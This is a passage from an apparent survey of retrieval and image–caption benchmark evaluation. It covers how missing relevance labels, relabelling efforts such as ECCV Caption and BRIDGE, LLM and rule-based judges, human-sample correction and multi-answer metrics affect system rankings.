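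CxC found far fewer new matches because of how Parekh and colleagues chose the candidates. They looked for pairs of images with similar captions and pairs of captions with similar images, had people rate those pairs, and used the ratings to choose which captions to test against which images. They did not use retrieval systems to propose candidates. Five people rated each image–caption pair, and an average of 3 or more counted as a match. By Chun and colleagues' count, 35,585 of 89,555 pairs were matches, compared with 25,000 in COCO.

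Parekh and colleagues scored four models with both sets of labels, and Recall@1 was about two points higher with the CxC labels for each model. For caption queries, the weakest model went from 30.3% to 32.5% and the strongest from 39.7% to 41.7%. The order stayed the same, except that two models tied at 37.9% moved 0.3 points apart. When Chun and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 models, the order was identical with both sets of labels. This agreement is weak support for COCO's order, because CxC still lacks more than three quarters of the matches that the later workers accepted, and most false misses on COCO are therefore also false misses on CxC.

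### New labels and a new metric

Chun and colleagues recommend scoring ECCV Caption with mAP@R, and they report a tau of only 0.47 between that score and Recall@1 on COCO 1K, a common version of the test that splits the images into five sets of 1,000. This figure combines several changes. ECCV Caption has new labels, a different metric, fewer queries and five times as many candidates per search. COCO 5K, which searches all 5,000 images at once, is a better starting point because its candidates are the same as ECCV Caption's. The other taus in the paper make it possible to take the changes one at a time:

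| First score | Second score | What changes | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO 1K Recall@1 | COCO 5K Recall@1 | Number of candidates | 0.89 |
| COCO 5K Recall@1 | CxC Recall@1 | A few labels | 1.00 |
| COCO 5K Recall@1 | ECCV Recall@1 | Many labels, and the queries | 0.65 |
| ECCV Recall@1 | ECCV mAP@R | Metric | 0.74 |
| COCO 5K Recall@1 | ECCV mAP@R | Labels, queries and metric | 0.39 |

The new labels reorder the models somewhat more than the new metric does. Ignoring ties, the tau of 0.65 for the new labels means that about 52 of the 300 pairs of models changed order, and the 0.74 for the new metric means about 39 did. Some of the 52 changes must come from ECCV Caption's smaller sample of queries. Scoring the 25 models with COCO's old labels on only those queries would show how many.

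Individual models moved for different reasons. These are their places among the 25, averaging caption and image queries:

| Model | COCO 5K Recall@1 | ECCV Recall@1 | ECCV mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| VinVL (fine-tuned) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ViLT (fine-tuned) | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| VSRN | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 12 | 19 | 21 |
| PCME (CutMix) | 16 | 9 | 3 |

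The top three models on COCO are also the top three on the new labels under the same metric. BLIP loses first place only under mAP@R, where the top six models are within two points of each other. Someone who needs one good image for a caption would still choose BLIP. The changes lower in the ranking are harder to dismiss, because ViLT and CLIP fall even when only the labels change.

The choice of metric depends on how the results will be used. Chun and colleagues collected 3,200 votes from crowd workers on lists of images, and report that workers much preferred a list with only the first image wrong to one with only the first image right. Recall@1 scores the first list 0 and the second 1. With eight correct images to find, mAP@R scores them 0.66 and 0.125, which agrees with the reported preference. The vote counts in the paper's appendix appear to be under the wrong labels, because as printed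 they show workers preferring lists whose first five images are all wrong. The reported preference is much more believable. But workers were choosing the list that looked more correct as a whole, and somebody who needs a single picture would choose differently.

### How the pool favours the systems that built it

An acceptable image that no proposer ranked in its top five has no label, unless COCO or CxC already had it. This causes pool bias, in which systems that contributed to the pool, or resemble those that did, score too high relative to others. Chun and colleagues measured it by rescoring the five proposers on the labels that came from only one of them at a time. These are Recall@1 scores for caption queries, with half credit for a partial yes:

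| Labels used | PVSE's score | VSRN's score | PCME's score | ViLT's score | CLIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From PVSE only | 76.5 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| From VSRN only | 63.6 | 80.1 | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| From PCME only | 67.6 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 58.8 | 52.6 |
| From ViLT only | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 62.0 | 42.8 |
| From CLIP only | 42.0 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| From all five | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

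Every model ranks first on the labels for its own proposals, though CLIP ties with ViLT. On all the labels together, CLIP comes last by eight points. The choice of proposer can also change which of two other models scores higher. PVSE scores 3.8 points above ViLT on VSRN's labels but 7.3 points below it on CLIP's.

A model's first result is always in its own pool, so adding other models' proposals should not change its Recall@1. The scores of PVSE, VSRN and PCME hardly change, but ViLT gains 10 points and CLIP gains 15. Perhaps the workers did not judge all of the proposals from ViLT and CLIP, or the versions that were scored returned different images from the versions that made the proposals. Either way, the table probably understates how much ViLT and CLIP would gain from a pool of their own.

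Chun and colleagues measure the bias as the average difference between the scores on a partial set of labels and the scores on all of them. With PVSE as the only proposer, the difference is 0.1 points for PVSE and 11.8 for the other four. The difference shrinks as they add proposers, which supports using several. But this test can't show that five are enough, because the five-model labels are the standard of comparison and the difference with all five must therefore be zero.

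PVSE, PCME and VSRN rank higher under ECCV mAP@R than under COCO Recall@1, while ViLT and CLIP rank lower. Chun and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels do not simply favour whichever models built the pool. It may also reflect a subtler bias. The three models that rose order images most alike, so a good result from one is more likely to have a label because another also proposed it. The three may also really be better at finding many matches, and these scores cannot distinguish the two explanations.

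#### Leaving one system out

A leave-one-system-out check applies the earlier test for TREC teams to one proposer at a time, to estimate how unfairly the labels would treat a newcomer. If a share $u$ of the omitted system's first results came from no other proposer, and judges accepted a share $a$ of these, its Recall@1 falls by

$$u \times a.$$

If 15% of a system's first results were unique and 80% of those were acceptable, the system would lose 12 points. A new system with equally unusual results would start at about the same disadvantage.

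For ECCV Caption, the check should also leave out PVSE, PCME and VSRN together. Removing only PVSE would change little if PCME had proposed most of the same images, so a small change would not be reassuring by itself. Chun and colleagues come close to the single-system check by computing scores with four of the five proposers, but they report only averages over the possible sets of four.

When the check shows a large handicap, the best remedy is to judge the new system's unlabelled results before scoring it. At 6 cents a pair, judging its first result for all 1,333 captions would cost at most about $80. For mAP@R, the judges would have to label results further down the list, and each newly accepted image would also change the older systems' scores.

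### How far judges agree

People can agree well on whether a caption is wrong if they have the same instructions. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image in a COCO test the caption of a similar image. Two annotators then judged 400 of the swapped captions and 100 control pairs, without knowing which were which. In results weighted to represent the full set, both annotators called 61.2% of the swapped captions wrong, and at least one called 65.7% wrong, so they disagreed on only 4.5%. Neither called the remaining 34.3% wrong, although those captions had been written for different images. Both also called 3 of 50 original COCO captions wrong.

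The instructions given to judges matter more than these numbers indicate. Weng and colleagues counted a caption with a wrong detail as wrong, but an ECCV Caption worker could mark it "Partially YES", which counted as a match. A caption that calls a grey object blue could therefore fail one test and pass the other, even if every judge saw the same thing.

Judges may also be too willing to accept what a model proposes. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four datasets used to test whether systems can find and name the objects in a picture. At least 11 people classified each object, and the researchers kept the share of votes for each class instead of a single answer. Annotators normally saw a suggested class, but others classified a small set of objects without one. The suggestion raised the average share of votes for that class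 by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and 7.0 points in Pascal VOC, but not at all in KITTI, a set of street scenes.

The same habit could inflate the number of accepted images in a relabelled search benchmark, where judges see mostly proposed matches. Random pairs would not reveal it, because even a careless judge can see that a caption about a kitchen doesn't match a photo of a zebra. Swapped captions that several careful judges have already rejected would make better controls.

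Penquitt and colleagues say the ranking of the detectors they tested was largely stable after relabelling. This is fair for COCO, where only 2 of the 15 pairs of detectors changed places. On KITTI, however, the scores of the three detectors trained on the original labels fell by more than half, and Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for any named object, rose from fourth to first. The new KITTI labels include objects in areas that the original labels marked as "don't care", so part of this reversal comes from a change in the task. The rest may come from models learning which objects the original annotators tended to skip.

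### How researchers use the new labels

Researchers now tend to report relabelled scores beside the original ones. *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching* (2025) adds ECCV Caption as a third test set to the captioning datasets COCO and Flickr30K. *Whispers from the Neighbors* uses both sets of new labels to check whether its method's improvement is real. The method compares a query with each image's other captions as well as with the image itself. Across six models, it raised Recall@1 for caption queries by 4.9 to 12.0 points on COCO's labels, 5.0 to 12.0 on CxC's and 3.1 to 11.5 on ECCV Caption's.

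The gain clearly does not come only from matching COCO's recorded pairs more often. CxC adds little support for that conclusion, since its labels are so close to COCO's. ECCV Caption is the harder test, but it is small, and only 643 of its captions were in the half of the test set that the researchers kept for evaluation. A refinement of the method added another 0.3 to 1.7 points on these captions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. If the original and refined versions get different results on 10% of these queries, the 95% margin is about 2.4 points, larger than any of the differences.

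## Accepting any valid answer: matching rules and language-model judges

Relabelling adds correct answers to a benchmark, but people have to label more items whenever a new system returns unlabelled ones. An automatic check can immediately score any item on whether it is acceptable, instead of whether it is the recorded answer. The check can be a fixed rule or a language model given the query and the item. Both make errors that an evaluator needs to measure.

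### Matching rules

For questions with short answers, a common rule counts a response or passage as correct if it contains the expected words. Such rules reject good answers that are spelled differently, as happened with "Air France" in Ye and colleagues' audit. They also accept text that contains the right words for another reason. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage for the query "when was the salvation army founded" that mentions 1878, the year the organisation took that name. NIST's assessors graded the passage irrelevant, but a rule with 1878 among its accepted answers would count it as correct.

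Counting shared words is even riskier for labelling whole pools. Agichtein and colleagues ranked each pool with BM25, a standard keyword formula, and gave the highest grades to the passages at the top. The resulting ranking of systems had a negative tau with the ranking under NIST's grades. Because the labels came from a keyword formula, they favored keyword systems.

In citation recommendation, some evaluators give partial credit for co-cited papers, meaning papers that the author did not cite but that other papers have cited together with one the author did. Färber and Jatowt (2020), in *Citation Recommendation*, found this rule in work by two research groups, while 15 of the 17 systems they surveyed used only the author's own citations as the answer key. New papers that nobody has cited yet cannot receive partial credit under this rule. According to *A Scalable Hybrid Research Paper Recommender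 System for Microsoft Academic* (2019), only about 32.5% of the papers in that index had been co-cited with another paper, partly because many reference lists were missing. Co-citation also reflects authors' habits. Many papers cite both PyTorch and Adam, so a system could earn credit for suggesting Adam where the author needed a source for PyTorch.

COCO has a rule with measured precision and recall. Its photographs have labels for 80 classes of object, such as "person" and "tennis racket". The rule accepts an image for a caption if it contains exactly the same classes as the caption's own photograph. Chun and colleagues compared the rule with their crowd workers' judgements:

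| Labels | Precision, image queries | Recall, image queries | Precision, caption queries | Recall, caption queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO pairs | 96.9% | 21.1% | 96.4% | 13.8% |
| Same object classes | 65.3% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 61.8% |

The rule finds more than four times as many of the acceptable images for a caption as COCO's own labels do, but about 43% of the images it accepts are wrong. For example, images of a man swinging a racquet and a man posing with one contain the same object classes, but "a man taking a swing at a tennis ball" describes only the first. For caption queries, dividing recall by precision suggests that the rule accepts about 1.09 images for every one that people accept, so the total looks about right even though many of the labels are wrong. Precision over the whole collection is probably lower still, because the workers judged only the retrieval models'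 top results.

### How an LLM judge works

*LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin, 2024) uses a typical prompt. The model receives the query, the passage, a definition of each grade and two labelled examples per grade. A passage gets grade 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it seems related but does not answer the query, 2 if its answer is unclear or hidden among other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The model explains its reasoning and then gives a grade.

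The evaluator must then decide which grades count as acceptable. TREC's Deep Learning track accepts grades of 2 and above. Some judges return a continuous score instead, and the best cut-off can differ between datasets. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned rerankers into judges by accepting every passage above a chosen score. For RankLLaMA 13B, the cut-off that best reproduced the order of systems by MRR was around 5 on the 2022 queries and around 0 on the 2023 queries. Another reranker, Rank1, gave scores mostly close to 0 or 1, so its cut-off mattered much less.

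A judge should be tested separately on acceptable and unacceptable items, because a judge that accepts almost everything can still have high overall agreement. Upadhyay and colleagues hid 90% of the relevant labels in three TREC collections and had GPT-3.5 fill them in. The resulting order of systems had a tau of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original order, compared with 0.51 to 0.72 when the hidden passages counted as irrelevant. Because every hidden label had a grade of 1 or higher, the experiment shows that the model can recognise relevant passages but does not test whether it also accepts irrelevant ones.

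### DREAM: judging by debate

Ban and colleagues designed a method called DREAM to reduce such errors. It uses two copies of the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and decides whether a passage supports a known answer to the query:

1. One copy starts from the position that the passage is relevant, the other from the position that it is not.
2. Each copy receives the query, the accepted answers, the passage and both starting positions. It quotes evidence from the passage, responds to the opposing position and gives its own label, which may differ from the position it started with.
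3. If the two labels agree, that label is final.
4. If they disagree, the copies read each other's arguments and try once more.
5. If they still disagree, three crowd workers read the passage and the arguments, and the majority decides.

The researchers tested DREAM on 700 pairs of queries and passages, 100 from each of seven datasets. Seven graduate-level specialists had labelled 212 of the passages relevant and 488 irrelevant. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on relevant passages and its accuracy on irrelevant ones, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, even though its ordinary accuracy would be about 70%. LARA, another method in the comparison, uses a single model and sends people the cases where it is least confident.

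| Method | Irrelevant passages rejected | Relevant passages accepted | Balanced accuracy | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LLM judge | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Crowd workers, three per passage | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |

The single judge missed very few relevant passages but accepted half of the irrelevant ones. At these rates it would accept about 450 of the 700 passages, and 54% of those would be irrelevant. For DREAM, the share would be about 16%.

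The rows for DREAM and LARA leave out the cases sent to people. Including them barely changes DREAM's balanced accuracy, which was 95.1% over all 700 pairs. On these difficult cases, the crowd workers' balanced accuracy was 92.0% when they could read the debate and 87.3% when they could not.

Most of the improvement over the single judge came from the first round. When a language model, rather than people, settled the remaining disagreements, balanced accuracy was 90.0% after one round, 93.3% after two and 93.2% after three. Adding debaters or mixing model families did not help. The single judge also had a different prompt, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain requires a second debater. A single model told to quote evidence and consider the opposite view might achieve part of the gain.

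The way the specialists worked may also have favored DREAM. To encourage balanced consideration, they saw arguments for and against each passage, written by a smaller Llama model. These arguments could have moved their labels closer to the outcome of a debate between Llama models.

### BRIDGE: new labels for seven datasets

Ban and colleagues then used DREAM to fill gaps in MS MARCO, Natural Questions and five question-answering datasets on subjects such as science and writing. They pooled the top ten results from 25 retrieval systems for 3,657 queries, which gave 296,053 candidates. A language model removed the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 116,622. The two debaters agreed on 104,438 of these in the first round and another 8,126 in the second. Crowd workers judged the last 4,056 for about $506.

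This process produced the 29,824 new positives mentioned earlier, which form the benchmark BRIDGE together with the original 6,976. Some of the new labels must be wrong. If DREAM accepted 8.1% of irrelevant passages, as it did in the 700-pair test, it would have added roughly 7,000 false positives, about a quarter of the new labels. This share is higher than in the test because irrelevant passages make up more of the BRIDGE pool. About 22,000 of the new positives would still be correct, so the original labels missed many good answers.

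On average, 17.1% of the passages in a system's top ten were new positives. The share ranged from 6.5% for Contriever, an older neural retriever, to 22.3% for MuGI, which uses a language model to rewrite the query before a keyword search. Systems with a larger share did not always gain more in Hit@10. The neural retriever Arctic had a share of 20.8% but gained only 11 points, because it already had a recorded passage in its top ten for most queries. BM25 had a share of 14.6% and gained 23 points.

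Twenty of the 25 systems changed rank, but this doesn't necessarily mean the ranking changed much. Ten swaps between neighbouring systems could move 20 of them and still leave tau at 0.93. The more informative result is which systems moved. ANCE and SBERT, two older neural retrievers, fell, while MuGI and SPLADE rose.

To check whether the new labels were more meaningful, the researchers had a language model answer the questions using each system's results. Retrieval and answering either both succeeded or both failed in 70% of cases before relabelling and in 84% afterwards. Part of this rise could be due to chance, because relabelling counts more retrievals as successes, which would increase agreement anyway if most answers were correct. Still, the increase from 59% to 88% on MS MARCO suggests that many of its apparent retrieval failures were false misses.

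### The dispute over machine labels

Supporters of LLM labels point out that human labels are imperfect too, particularly when the person judging is not the person who searched. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) describes collecting careful feedback from real searchers, then choosing the prompt whose labels matched it best. Those labels matched the searchers' preferences better than labels from several groups of human labellers did. This is a good argument for using LLM judges after checking them against the system's users, but a weaker one for using a prompt that nobody has checked on the task.

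#### Leniency

LLM judges often accept more passages than people do. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with NIST assessors on the 2020 Deep Learning track. The models' agreement with the assessors was between 0.32 and 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mainly because the models accepted far more passages. Changing the prompt lowered one model's alpha from 0.49 to 0.33.

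Gienapp and colleagues attribute the models' better results on the order of systems to their being about equally lenient with every system. But even uniform leniency makes systems harder to tell apart. By the earlier correction for a judge's errors, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by $s - f$, the judge's acceptance rate for acceptable items minus its rate for unacceptable ones. For the single judge from the DREAM test, $s - f$ is 0.975 − 0.498, or about 0.48. A true lead of ten points therefore shows up as less than five, and an evaluator needs many more queries to distinguish it from noise.

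Leniency can also favour particular systems. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models overrate irrelevant passages that contain the query's words. A judge with this bias would raise the scores of keyword systems more than those of other systems.

The reliability of LLM labels also depends on the metric, but findings differ on which metrics are reliable. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on a specialised Brazilian Portuguese collection, supports using LLM labels to compare systems by nDCG@10 or MRR, but not by precision or recall at 10. Gienapp and colleagues found precision and recall fairly stable across sources of labels, and reciprocal rank the least stable. An evaluator should use a sample with human labels to test the metric that the benchmark will report.

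#### Circularity

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argue that judging relevance with a language model is not fundamentally different from reranking with one. Ian Soboroff likewise calls both "essentially predictions of relevance". If so, using a language model to judge a ranker means comparing one set of predictions with another. A ranker that agrees with the judge scores well even when both are wrong, and a ranker better than the judge loses credit wherever it is right and the judge is wrong.

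Meng and colleagues tested this with eight rerankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. Each one judged the results of all eight and of a plain keyword search. Every judge tended to give the best scores to itself and other members of its family. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judges each ranked itself first and the other second. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also rated each other well above Rank1, which they sometimes placed close to the keyword search.

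A reranker used as a judge is almost guaranteed to favor itself here. It ranks passages by score and then accepts the highest-scoring ones, so by its own labels it makes no ranking mistakes. A judge's preference for related models is more worrying, because the obvious way to avoid circularity is to use a different model as the judge, and that model may still have similar training data or tendencies. A judge from another family is safer but may have its own biases, as the treatment of Rank1 shows.

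#### Errors among the best systems

Machine labels can have a high overall tau and still put the top systems in the wrong order, as the sparse human labels did on MS MARCO. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a test by Clarke and Dietz in which the rankings of 75 systems under human and machine labels had a tau of 0.89. As they removed the weakest systems step by step, tau fell to 0.51 for the top 20. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.51 means that about 47 of the 190 pairs among those 20 systems were in the opposite order.

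This is a serious problem for anyone using machine labels to decide which new system is best. But the machine labels may not have caused all 47 reversals, since human labels often cannot separate strong systems either. Schmidt and colleagues compared 14 modern rerankers and found that NIST's grades showed a statistically significant difference for only 14 of the 91 pairs on the 2019 queries and 37 on the 2020 queries. The order within the other pairs could easily change with a new sample of queries. A fairer test would count how often the machine labels reverse a difference that is significant under the human labels.

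### Alternatives to a single prompt

#### A classifier for each topic

A general prompt is not tailored to a particular assessor's threshold for relevance. Gienapp and colleagues instead train a small classifier for each query on labels from the person who judged it. They start with monoT5 and add a small set of weights for each query. They deliberately overfit each classifier to one assessor's idea of relevance for one query, so it can't be used as a general ranker. This removes the most direct form of circularity.

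With 64 to 256 human labels per topic, the classifiers had alphas of 0.81 to 0.88. The rank correlation between system rankings based on the classifiers' labels and those based on human labels was 0.84 to 0.89 for nDCG@10, compared with 0.64 to 0.85 for prompted models. For nDCG@50, the correlation was 0.96 to 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.87. The classifiers' advantage was statistically significant in every comparison at depth 50, but often not at depth 10.

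The 2020 collection averages about 211 judged passages per topic, so a classifier trained on 256 labels would have few left to predict. The alpha of 0.81 with 64 labels is a better measure of how well the method works. The method also makes little sense for a benchmark with one recorded item per query unless somebody first labels dozens of items for each query.

#### Programs that apply the rubric

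Agichtein and colleagues have a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write three short Python programs for each topic. Each program checks whether a passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns each program's results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down. People can read the programs, which always give the same passage the same label.

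The researchers compared the programs with the topic classifiers and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 used as a direct judge. They measured agreement with NIST's grades using alpha, which gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones. Robust04 and TREC-COVID contain longer documents.

| Method | Human labels per topic | DL 2019 | DL 2020 | DL 2021 | DL 2022 | Robust04 | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
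| Programs | 0 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Programs | 16 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Topic classifier | 16 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

With 16 labels, the programs agreed with NIST more than the direct judge did on short passages, but not on the longer documents. The classifiers did much worse on Robust04, where they accepted far too many documents and only 3.5% of the test documents were relevant. Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge that their programs, with 16 labels, agree with NIST less than classifiers trained on the 64 to 256 labels that Gienapp and colleagues recommend.

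The benefit depends heavily on which 16 passages are labelled. The researchers took about equal numbers from each grade, which requires knowing the grades beforehand. Labelling the top three keyword results instead changed alpha by at most 0.03. An evaluator who starts without grades will therefore probably see a smaller benefit than the table shows.

Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, which is cheaper than the direct judge once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents. Most of their decisions depend on word lists, so they can make the same mistakes as string matching. For a query about "cold bridging", every program looked for phrases such as "thermal bridge" and rejected a passage that explained how heat and cold travel across a bridge in the insulation. Across all systems in each of four TREC tracks, tau was 0.87 to 0.91 without labels and 0.93 to 0.94 with 16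 labels. Tau was lower among the ten best systems, as with every automatic method in the study.

#### Calibrated preferences

The method that Schmidt and colleagues call rubric-calibrated preferences adds an absolute standard to side-by-side comparisons, which cannot show whether the winner is any good. A language model first runs the tournament described earlier, giving document $i$ on query $j$ a score $b_{ij}$. It then checks each document against five yes-or-no criteria, ranging from whether the topic fits to whether the treatment is thorough. The calibrated score is

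$$\tau_j b_{ij} + \alpha_j,$$

where $\tau_j$ and $\alpha_j$ are constants fitted for each query so that documents with the same calibrated score are equally likely to pass each criterion, whatever the query. The order within a query stays the same, but scores from different queries become comparable. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

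The researchers had 46 paid annotators grade 2,268 documents without seeing any labels or scores. The calibrated scores ranked a useful document above one that was not useful 91.0% of the time. The datasets' labels did so 65.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Annotators found 27.8% of the unlabelled documents useful and 37.5% of the labelled ones not useful. In 185 comparisons of two rerankers, exactly one of two metrics, nDCG with the calibrated scores or nDCG with the datasets' labels, agreed with the annotators. The metric that agreed was nDCG with the calibrated scores in 72.4% of these comparisons, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

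This study also offers some evidence on circularity. Two rerankers from the company ZeroEntropy, trained on language models' preferences, rose from the bottom two places of 14 to the top two when the new scores replaced the old labels on NanoBEIR. A bias shared by the judge and the rerankers would produce this result. But in 66 comparisons where the new scores favoured a ZeroEntropy reranker and the old labels favoured its rival, the annotators preferred the ZeroEntropy reranker 78.8% of the time. Much of the rise therefore seems to reflect better results. The annotators answered questions similar to the judge's five criteria, so their judgments are not completely independent of the judge's.

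### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

An evaluator can combine a few reliable human labels with many unreliable machine ones. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses machine labels for the whole collection and estimates their error from a random sample that humans have also labeled.

Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 queries, and the evaluator wants to know how often a system's first result is acceptable. People judge the first result for 200 randomly chosen queries, and an LLM judge labels all 5,000. On the 4,800 queries without human labels, the judge accepts 80% of the results. On the other 200, the two sets of labels compare as follows:

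| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 126 | 4 | 130 |
| People reject | 32 | 38 | 70 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

People accept 65% of the sample and the judge accepts 79%, so the judge's rate is 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 points from the 80% gives a corrected estimate of 66%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ for the machine labels:

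$$\lambda\,\bar{g}_U + \left(\bar{z}_L - \lambda\,\bar{g}_L\right).$$

Here $\bar{g}_U$ is the judge's acceptance rate on the queries without human labels, $\bar{g}_L$ is its rate on the human-labelled sample, and $\bar{z}_L$ is the human rate on that sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple correction above, and setting it to 0 removes the machine labels from the estimate. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased. A well-chosen $\lambda$ also makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human sample alone.

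| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | Does not include the judge's bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 65.0% | 6.6 points |
| Both, with $\lambda$ = 1 | 66.0% | 5.7 points |
| Both, with $\lambda$ = 0.7 | 65.7% | 5.3 points |

In this example, adding the machine labels helps as much as adding about 100 more human labels. The benefit depends on how closely the judge's labels track human labels on individual items. A judge that was consistently strict or lenient but otherwise tracked human opinion would help more, and one that assigned labels at random would not help.

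The same approach can work for metrics that need labels on several results per query. In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) extend it to Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant. They report needing as few as 100 human-labelled queries alongside 10,000 unlabelled examples.

The human sample has to be random. The 4,056 passages that DREAM sent to crowd workers would not qualify, because they are the ones on which the debaters disagreed, and the judge's error rate on them could be very different from its rate on other passages. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results. Evaluators who use earlier results to choose the next comparison need a version designed for adaptive sampling.

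As in the earlier audits, each system needs its own correction. Suppose the judge accepts 78% of a second system's results, both on the 4,800 queries and in the sample, and people accept 70% of those in the sample. The correction is then 8 points instead of 14, and the second system's estimate is 70%. That is four points above the first system's 66%, although the second system was two points behind on the judge's ratings alone. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than five points, so 200 human labels may still be too few to establish which system is better.

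## Scoring against several accepted answers

When a query has several accepted answers, the evaluator needs a rule for scoring a ranking against them. Changing the rule can reorder systems even when the labels stay the same, as it did when mAP@R replaced Recall@1 on ECCV Caption.

Consider the question "When did the bridge open, and what did it cost?" Suppose a collection has four accepted passages, three that give the opening date and one that gives the cost. A system returns:

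1. a passage with the opening date
2. another passage with the opening date
3. a passage about a different bridge
4. the passage with the cost

Four judges checked every accepted passage. All four accepted the first result, and three accepted each of the others. The table shows scores for this list and for the same list with the third date passage in place of the cost passage.

| Rule | Date, date, wrong, cost | Date, date, wrong, date |
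|---|---|---|
| Any accepted passage counts (Hit@4) | 1 | 1 |
| Every accepted passage must appear | 0 | 0 |
| Share of accepted passages found (Recall@4) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Graded by share of judges (nDCG@4) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of facts found (Coverage@4) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Less credit for repeated facts (α-nDCG@4) | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The second list never gives the cost, but only the last two rules score it lower. Coverage@k comes from *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for searching technical documents, and is the share of a question's facts that appear in the top k results. The older metric α-nDCG adds up

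$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}\sum_t r_{it}\,(1-\alpha)^{c_{it}}$$

and divides by the same sum for the ideal ordering. Here $r_{it}$ is 1 if result $i$ states fact $t$ and 0 if it does not, and $c_{it}$ is the number of earlier results that stated the same fact. With α at 0.5, as in the table, each repeat of a fact earns half as much as the one before.

### Choosing a rule

Marking a ranking correct if it contains any accepted answer suits a person who needs only one. A system can score well under this rule by returning many different guesses, since only one has to be right. Scoring only the first result prevents this.

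Recall, the share of accepted items that a system finds, suits someone who must not miss a document, such as a lawyer preparing a case. Near-duplicates inflate recall. If the dataset's builders cut one web page into three accepted passages, a system that finds the page gets credit for three items. Lengthening the list also never lowers recall, so the evaluator should fix the length or report precision too.

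Grading an answer by the share of judges who accept it makes sense when reasonable people disagree about what is acceptable. However, the share measures agreement rather than quality, so an uninformative answer that nobody objects to can receive a higher grade than a useful one that some judges doubt.

Giving one credit per fact suits someone gathering evidence for a report, but not a reader who wants two independent sources for the same claim. Coverage@k also favours very long passages, which can contain many facts, and does not penalise irrelevant results. *FreshStack* reports it alongside α-nDCG, which gives less credit when irrelevant results push useful ones down the list. But *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics* (2018) points out that α-nDCG's discount ignores how relevant the earlier results were, so a passage that barely mentions a fact reduces the credit for a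 later one that explains it well.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this kind of gaming when they extended BRIGHT in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*. For each of 739 questions, experts listed the separate points that a good answer must cover, 3.7 on average, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Each point's weight is its rating divided by the total for that question, so ratings of 5, 3 and 2 become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A system therefore gains little from retrieving passages on minor points.

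The annotators also merged passages from the same web page that supported the same point, so that near-duplicates wouldn't earn extra credit. They split passages that covered several points, so that long passages wouldn't have an advantage. The weights seem fairly stable, since when independent reviewers rescored 50 questions, their agreement with the original ratings was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

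### One fact in several places

Repetition is common in financial, legal and patent documents. *RARE* (2026) builds text-search benchmarks for collections of these documents by breaking them into single facts and tracking which passages repeat each fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to existing benchmarks. It measures how often long documents with charts and tables repeat a fact outside the recorded evidence, and how much this changes the scores.

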